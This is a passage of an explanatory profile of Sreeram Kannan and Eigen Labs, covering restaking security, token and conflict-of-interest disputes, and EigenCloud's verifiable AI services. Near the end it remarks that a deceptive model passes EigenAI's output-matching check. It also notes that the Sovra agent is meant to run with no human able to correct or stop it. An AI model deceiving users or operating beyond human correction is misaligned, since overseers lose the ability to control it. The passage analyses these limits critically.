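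According to *Elastic Restaking Networks* (2025), finding a profitable attack of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large networks. The test in the white paper avoids this problem by being stricter than necessary. A network that passes is safe, but one that fails may be safe too. *Elastic Restaking Networks* also reports that in some networks, stake shared among services, as in EigenLayer, withstands shocks better than the same amount split into separate pools.

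Most of this work assumes that stakers attack for profit, but *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (2026) models operational failures that cause several positions to lose stake together. *Financial Dynamics and Interconnected Risk of Liquid Restaking* (2026) finds that the threat to Ethereum itself is small for now, because restaked ether is a small share of all staked ether and an attacker would need more than a third of the total. That small share does not protect people who have restaked.

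### Deposits, points and a token

On 28 March 2023, Eigen Labs announced a $50 million funding round led by Blockchain Capital, with Coinbase Ventures and Polychain Capital among the other investors. EigenLayer opened for deposits that June. Andreessen Horowitz invested $100 million in 2024. Deposits peaked at about $20 billion and had fallen to $11 billion by the autumn of 2024, according to DL News.

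The company's first AVS was EigenDA, the data availability service. It uses the kind of coding described earlier, so operators don't each have to store a full copy. With 100 operators, each stores about a fiftieth of the data, and together they store only two copies' worth. Kannan said in his talk that a test version could take in 12.4 megabytes per second, about ten times what Ethereum planned to offer.

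Demand for such services probably doesn't explain $20 billion of deposits. EigenLayer gave depositors points, which officially had no value, but people collected them because they expected to exchange them for a token. According to CoinDesk, the company did little to discourage this. Other companies built liquid restaking services on EigenLayer that give depositors a tradable token for their restaked ether. The white paper had ruled out issuing such a token because holders would struggle to see which slashing risks they were taking. EigenLayer didn't issue one, but it couldn't stop others from doing so.

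Critics compared restaking to the reuse of collateral before the 2008 financial crisis. Fortune (2024) wrote that a small project could draw on the security of almost $95 billion of staked ether, much as a small business relies on Google's security, but that the same collateral could end up supporting more and more obligations.

The EIGEN distribution turned many depositors against the company. People who had deposited before 15 March 2024 could claim tokens starting in May, in proportion to their points, but Blockworks reported that they couldn't sell or transfer them until a later, unannounced date. Eigen Labs also excluded residents of some countries, including the United States, to avoid breaking US securities law. Kannan told CoinDesk that he had been trying to protect token holders by blocking transfers until the main features were ready, but admitted that "it just blew up in the most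 negative possible manner".

A second distribution followed in September. Blockworks' *Web3 Watch* (2024) puts it at 86 million tokens, about 5.1% of the supply, with 70 million for stakers and operators. Tokens were tradable by early October, when a thief who had broken into an email thread diverted 1.67 million EIGEN meant for an investor and sold them, according to The Defiant. Slashing was six months away, so the company had not waited for all the main features before allowing trading.

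### Payments to researchers and employees

The first conflict-of-interest dispute involved Justin Drake and Dankrad Feist, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports Ethereum's development. In May 2024 it emerged that both were paid advisers to EigenLayer. Drake said his tokens could eventually be worth millions of dollars. A year earlier, he had urged EigenLayer to treat restaking, like AI, as a technology with systemic risks that needed its own alignment team.

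Both men said the money wouldn't influence them, and Drake promised to pass on everything he earned. Critics replied that nobody paid that much could guarantee their own impartiality. Kannan told DL News that the arrangement was "fully transparent" and that the Foundation had asked to announce it itself. The Foundation didn't answer DL News' questions about this. People were complaining that the agreement had been hidden from the public, and telling the Foundation would not have addressed that. The Foundation's director said she was speeding up work on a formal policy, according to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says it's working to address potential conflicts of interest* (2024).

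On 15 August 2024, Sam Kessler and Danny Nelson reported in CoinDesk's *Top Crypto Startup Drove Other Projects' Airdrops to Its Employees* that Eigen Labs had sent a list of employees' wallet addresses to projects that were about to give away tokens. The reporters rebuilt the list from wallets employees had disclosed on social media, and checked most of it with insiders. Three projects, Ether.Fi, Renzo and AltLayer, had each set aside the same number of tokens for every employee. At peak prices the three allocations were worth about $127,000 per person, and employees claimed nearly $5 million in all.

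Accounts differ on who asked for the payments, though nobody disputes that they were made. Eigen Labs said it sent the list only to teams that had offered tokens, and Ether.Fi's chief executive confirmed that he had requested it. He added that Eigen Labs had told him Kannan wasn't taking part. But an anonymous developer at another project said the list arrived unrequested and that the company's influence would have made it difficult to refuse. CoinDesk found no evidence that Eigen Labs favoured projects that paid. A week later, CoinDesk's *Crypto Airdrops Ban U.S. Users, but Americans Are Claiming Tokens Anyway* (2024) reported that US employees appeared to have claimed tokens that US residents were barred from receiving.

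Kannan disputed the August investigation point by point on the Blockworks podcast *Bell Curve*. Eigen Labs' written reply, *Community Update*, states that the company knew of no employee pressuring any team, that the projects had also rewarded many other companies, and that Eigen Labs had already stopped such payments to employees in May. A founder of another EigenLayer project told Blockworks, in *Airdrop backscratching is crypto’s latest dilemma*, that he had never received such a request.

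The claim of pressure therefore rests on one anonymous source, and one project's good experience can't disprove it. DL News later wrote that CoinDesk had reported pressure on "partner companies", which is a stronger claim than CoinDesk published. Even without pressure, there was a conflict of interest, because Eigen Labs promoted projects in its ecosystem and called itself credibly neutral while those projects were paying its staff. It accepted that this could create bad incentives when it changed the policy. Employees kept the tokens they had already claimed.

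### Slashing arrives in 2025

EigenLayer took deposits for almost two years before any service could slash them. Slashing became available on April 17, 2025 (The Defiant, *EigenLayer Activates Mainnet Slashing on April 17*). Until then, an operator who cheated an AVS could lose fees and reputation, but not restaked ether. By the white paper's definition, the services had almost no cryptoeconomic security from EigenLayer, regardless of how much people had deposited. Cryptonewz (2025) reported criticism that the technology had not matched the pitch, when EigenLayer held more than $7 billion.

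Even then, slashing applied only where a service had adopted it and an operator had agreed to that service's conditions. Counts of the services involved range from 39 in Cryptonewz to more than 190 in The Defiant, possibly because the larger figure includes projects still in development.

The new design also lets operators earmark part of their stake for a particular service, as Eigen Labs' *Intro to Slashing on EigenLayer* explains, so that one service's failure doesn't use up another's protection. But earmarked stake no longer backs the other services. If the $100 million in the first example is split equally, each service has about $33 million behind it, less than the $40 million an attacker could take, so each is now unsafe on its own. Protecting all three takes more than $120 million, as it did when they shared the stake, but each service can now check its own protection without knowing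 what the others are doing.

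## EigenCloud, AI agents and his current role

### From restaking to a cloud platform

In June 2025, two months after slashing went live, Eigen Labs launched EigenCloud, a platform that combines EigenLayer and EigenDA with two newer products: EigenCompute, which runs programs, and EigenVerify, which settles disputes about whether they ran correctly. Until then the company had mostly rented out security to people building blockchain services, and now it wanted ordinary software developers as customers too. a16z crypto bought $70 million of EIGEN to support the plan, according to EigenCloud's launch announcement. The Eigen Foundation sold the tokens, so it's unclear how much of the money Eigen Labs could spend.

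On 8 July the company laid off 29 people, about a quarter of its staff. A spokesperson said money wasn't the reason, but Kannan came close to contradicting that in a note to employees, quoted in Blockworks' *Eigen Labs lays off 25% of employees, turns focus to EigenCloud*. He wrote that the change would "give us years of runway", meaning years before the company's money ran out. Both statements can be true if Eigen Labs had enough cash but expected EigenCloud to take years to pay for itself. In his public statement, reproduced in The Block's *Eigen Labs lays off 25% of workforce to focus on EigenCloud* (2025), he didn't mention runway and spoke of pursuing a single goal.

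EigenCompute and a new service, EigenAI, opened to a limited group of developers on 30 September. EigenCompute runs a developer's program inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a sealed-off part of a computer that the computer's owner can't look into. The enclave can issue a signed statement of which code it is running. EigenAI runs language models, starting with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) OpenAI has published. In a statement in SiliconANGLE's *EigenCloud launches platform for ‘verifiable’ AI infrastructure* (2025), Kannan said that AI agents would "remain functional toys" until somebody fixed the lack of transparency.

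"While others debate AI safety, developers on EigenCloud are shipping autonomous agents," EigenCloud wrote in its announcement, adding that these agents manage real money. But in the same announcement, the company advised against using either service for production work yet, and said the EIGEN it was setting aside for EigenAI couldn't be slashed during this phase. EigenLayer had also taken deposits before it introduced penalties.

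### The 2026 letter and his present post

Kannan explained the company's next change in a letter that EigenCloud (2026) published in late February. He wrote that Eigen Labs had built for markets that valued future infrastructure, but markets now valued immediate revenue. "That gap has cost us," he wrote. The market for selling only to developers was real, he said, but small for now. The company would therefore make apps and agents for the public itself instead of waiting for others to build on its platform.

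One product since then is Project Darkbloom, which runs AI models on otherwise idle Macs, according to EigenCloud's *AI* (2026). On his personal page, its co-creator kydo (2026) reports more than 200 million requests by early October. He also describes his time on Eigen Labs' executive team in the past tense. The company has changed how it describes itself too. On its careers page, Eigen Labs warns that a few large AI labs are consolidating control, and presents open networks as "the only credible counterforce".

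Kannan signed the February letter as founder and chief executive. Blockworks also lists him as chief executive, and he apparently still held the post in early December 2026.

Kannan has a financial stake in the plan. In the letter, he wrote that he had never sold an EIGEN token and didn't intend to until well after the last locked tokens unlock in October 2027. He didn't say how many he owns. If his own tokens follow that schedule, he couldn't have sold some of them anyway, so his stated plan to hold beyond 2027 means more than the fact that he hasn't sold yet. His case for agents is also a case for buying what EigenCloud sells. That doesn't make it wrong, but it is a good reason to examine it step by step.

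### Why he thinks agents need blockchains

Kannan starts from the argument he took from *Sapiens* that humans did so well because huge numbers of strangers can cooperate, using shared inventions such as money, law and contracts. This cooperation needs commitments as well as communication. Two strangers can agree on a price in a minute, but neither will send the goods or the money first unless something holds the other to the deal.

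Kannan argues that AI makes thinking quick and easy but leaves the process of making commitments as slow as before. EigenCloud's *Intelligence Is Accelerating. Coordination Has to Keep Up* (2026), the company's expanded version of an interview he gave to a16z crypto, gives the example of an agent that makes a decision in a second and then waits three days for a person to countersign.

In a spring 2026 talk in New York, which EigenCloud published in written form as *Agents Will Become Companies*, Kannan argued that agents are held back more by a lack of rights than by a lack of ability. People can own property, sign agreements, take on liabilities and found companies, but agents can't. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had given much the same list to explain why AI isn't a new species. Eigen Labs responds that every item on the list is a coordination problem, and that blockchains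 exist to solve such problems.

Software can already hold property in a sense, because a smart contract can receive money and pay it out only under the rules in its code. In Blockworks' *Software as a founder*, Kannan says blockchains "allow programs to own property", and that this is what a smart contract is.

But a language model is far too large to run as a smart contract, because every node would have to repeat its work. It has to run elsewhere, so the contract depends on reports of what it did. Kannan concludes that an agent can be part of a contract only if other people can check its code, its data and its model's output, and if violations cost somebody money. In the February letter he assigns these jobs to his products: EigenCompute for the code, EigenDA for the data, EigenAI for the output and EigenLayer for the penalties.

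The step about property is the weakest. A contract that holds ether controls where the ether goes, but most of what a business owns isn't on a blockchain. Kannan answers that ownership, for an agent, "equals agent identity plus credentials", and his examples include a website and a key to an account with the payment company Stripe. An agent with the only copy of that key controls the account until Stripe closes it. But the agent only possesses a password, and a court would probably still look for a person or company behind it. Eigen Labs concedes part of this, writing that only courts and legislatures can decide whether a smart contract can have enforceable limited liability.

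Liability through slashing is also limited to the amount staked. An agent that has staked $10,000 and does $50,000 of damage loses $10,000, and somebody else bears the other $40,000.

### Sovra and the agentic company

Kannan thinks agents will become companies if the premises hold. He describes a digital business as a bundle of digital property, such as websites, code, payment accounts and a brand. If an agent controls the whole bundle, investors who hold tokens in the agent own part of a business run by something that can't quit. He thinks this would fix a common weakness of crypto tokens, whose holders often have little claim on anything once the team leaves. "We remove the team from the picture," he said in New York, though in the written version people still matter as contractors and contributors. He expects agentic companies to become a trillion-dollar asset class over time. EigenCloud's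 *From wallet to company* predicts that most of them will fail, but that people will try far more of them.

The company's main example is Sovra, an AI cartoonist that went live in February 2026. Every six hours it auctions a cartoon. People bid with an idea for a drawing, and the highest bid wins unless it fails a check for malicious proposals. Sovra takes payment in stablecoins, tokens that track the dollar. It runs in an enclave on EigenCloud, which holds its passwords, while smart contracts control its funds. Under the plan, outsiders will propose changes to its code and a prediction market will decide which to adopt. EigenCloud's *Sovra* (2026), the launch post by the developer Gajesh, credits Kannan, Deb and Raynor with much of the thinking.

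Sovra falls some way short of Kannan's own definition of an agentic company. It had no token at launch, so nobody could invest in it. Its roadmap still included giving the agent ownership of its Twitter account and all its assets, having it pay for its own computing, and getting its developer to renounce ownership. Eigen Labs later wrote that Sovra pays for its computing and, in EigenCloud's *Building for the Agentic Era*, that it manages its money "within the boundaries set by its developer". *From wallet to company* goes further and presents Sovra as financially self-sustaining, but gives no figures for its income or spending.

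### One request through EigenAI

It is hard to check a model's output by running the model again, because on ordinary hardware the second run often gives a different answer. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1000 if you add from the left, because 1004 rounds to 1000 both times. If you add the two fours first, you get 1008, which rounds to 1010. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of threads, and the order can change between runs. The differences are tiny, but one of them can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and then everything after that word may change too.

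*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), which Kannan co-authored, describes a system that removes this variation and adds a penalty. For example, a prediction market might ask a model whether a bill passed before a deadline. The market's software signs a request that fixes everything that could affect the result: the software package, GPU type, driver version, rule for choosing words, random seed and prompt. An operator with a deposit on EigenLayer then runs the model under those conditions. The code adds numbers in the same order every time, and the seed makes the random choices repeatable.

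The operator then signs a receipt with short fingerprints of the request and the output. It encrypts the full text of both and posts the receipt and the encrypted log to EigenDA, so it can't change its account later. Alves and colleagues list the operator among those who never see readable text, which seems to conflict with the operator running the prompt and encrypting the text.

The answer is provisional during a challenge period and becomes final if nobody objects. If someone does, EigenVerify draws a committee of verifiers, weighted by stake, and each starts an enclave with the approved software. Several servers hold shares of the decryption key and release them only to an enclave that proves what code it's running. The enclave rebuilds the key, decrypts the log, runs the request again and compares the new output with the old one byte by byte. The verifiers then vote, and if fewer than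 two thirds report a match, the operator loses its stake, part of which goes to the challenger and the verifiers.

There is also a cheaper audit, in which a few verifiers rerun a request but can't slash anyone. Regular checks matter because an operator may weigh what it gains by cheating, G, against the stake it would lose, S. If π is the chance of a challenge, cheating loses money on average when

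π > G / (G + S).

With a stake of $100,000, challenging about 1% of requests is enough if the gain is $1,000, but a gain of $50,000 requires challenging a third of them.

The team tested repeatability on two machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs, using 1,000 prompts that covered summarizing, reasoning and writing code. All 10,000 runs matched exactly. Outputs also matched when the team varied the batch size by 20% and when other programs were competing for the same GPUs. Outputs from an H100 never matched those from an older A100, so verifiers need the same type of GPU as the operator. Making the outputs repeatable increased the total time per request by about 1.8%.

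This is good evidence that exact repetition works on matching hardware. It's weaker evidence about rare failures, because even with no mismatches in 10,000 independent runs, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000. Faulty memory caused mismatches during testing until the team turned on error correction, and such mismatches look the same as fraud in a byte comparison. Alves and colleagues say they evaluate the cost of audits and full challenges, but they report no figures for either.

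Detecting fraud takes only one honest verifier, since a single rerun on the right hardware produces the correct bytes. Punishing it takes a vote, and the design assumes that honest verifiers hold at least two thirds of the stake. This assumption mainly protects honest operators. If 40% of a committee lies, a cheating operator gets only 40% support, less than the two thirds it needs, and loses its stake. But an honest operator gets 60%, which is also too little, so it loses its stake even though most of the committee reproduced its answer.

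### What a matching output proves

If the model in the prediction market misreads a news report and rules that the bill passed when it failed, every honest verifier reproduces the mistake exactly. The operator keeps its deposit, and the people who bet correctly lose their money. A match shows that the stated model ran on the stated input. This rules out a real kind of fraud, in which a provider secretly swaps in a cheaper model or edits the prompt, but it isn't evidence that the answer is true or that the model has good aims. A model that deceives its user still passes the check if the verifiers' runs produce the same deceptive output.

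EigenAI also penalizes the operator rather than the model. The operator puts up a deposit and loses it for misreporting a computation, but an operator who faithfully runs a harmful agent keeps the deposit. In his letter, Kannan describes agents taking on liabilities themselves through slashing, which could at least compensate victims up to the size of the stake. Slashing would deter an agent only if the prospect of losing money affected its model's decisions, which the EigenAI tests don't measure.

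Exact re-execution also requires the model's weights. Those of gpt-oss-120b are public, but Eigen Labs' kit for building agents also lets developers choose models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose leading models have secret weights. Sovra seems to use such models, since the description in a public copy of its code, *Sovra*, lists Claude and Gemini among its components. The enclave can prove which code sent a question to Claude, but an outsider can't rerun Claude to check the reply.

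Kannan doesn't seem to have answered these objections directly. The closest reply is in the company's version of his a16z crypto interview, which argues that smart contracts constrain agents as well as freeing them, because an agent has to meet the agreed conditions or forfeit its stake. This is convincing for conditions that software can check, such as a spending limit, but much less so for "give honest advice". The company also admits there that proving a computation costs more than running it, sometimes far more, and that the full version of a self-owning agent depends on unsettled legal questions. It describes its three-year forecast as a bet that many careful people wouldn't make.

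*Self-Sovereign Agent*, by Qu, Zhao and colleagues, discusses the security, social and governance problems the same prospect could bring. Sovra's design goals already suggest one such problem. Its developer wants it to keep running without any human holding the keys. An investor might like that because nobody could seize the business, but nobody could correct or stop the agent either.

### Deposits and fees in late 2026

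The company's adaptation of the interview, from May 2026, put the amount staked at "close to twenty billion dollars". DefiLlama, a site that tracks deposits on blockchains, shows $8.8 billion at the end of April and $5.8 billion at the end of May. Its count leaves out staked EIGEN, but that was worth only about $31 million in December, so the omission is unlikely to explain the gap. Twenty billion would have been about right the previous summer, when deposits reached a record $22.1 billion on 14 August 2025. By 2 December 2026 they had fallen to about $4.15 billion. These dollar values also move with the price of ether.

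Maldonado (2026), in *Restaking después de la fiebre*, put all restaking at $10 billion in October and wrote that it earned hardly any fees. He is right about the fees, but his total looks too high next to DefiLlama's, which was $4.7 billion for the whole category in early December.

EIGEN traded at about $0.11 in early December, 98% below its December 2024 high. In his February letter, Kannan had promised fee mechanisms designed to pass value from EigenCloud's business to the token. In late September, DefiLlama's *EigenCloud (prev. EigenLayer) (EIGEN) Price* still listed the fee switch as off, with no buybacks.

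DefiLlama counts as fees everything that stakers and operators earn through EigenLayer. These fees fell from $19 million in January 2025 to about $163,000 in November 2026. In the 30 days to 2 December they totaled $171,086, a rate at which someone with $10,000 restaked would earn about $5 a year. Of that total, $164,304 was incentives, tokens handed out to encourage participation, and less than $7,000 came from all other sources. The protocol itself kept nothing, though these figures don't cover whatever Eigen Labs earns by selling computing directly.
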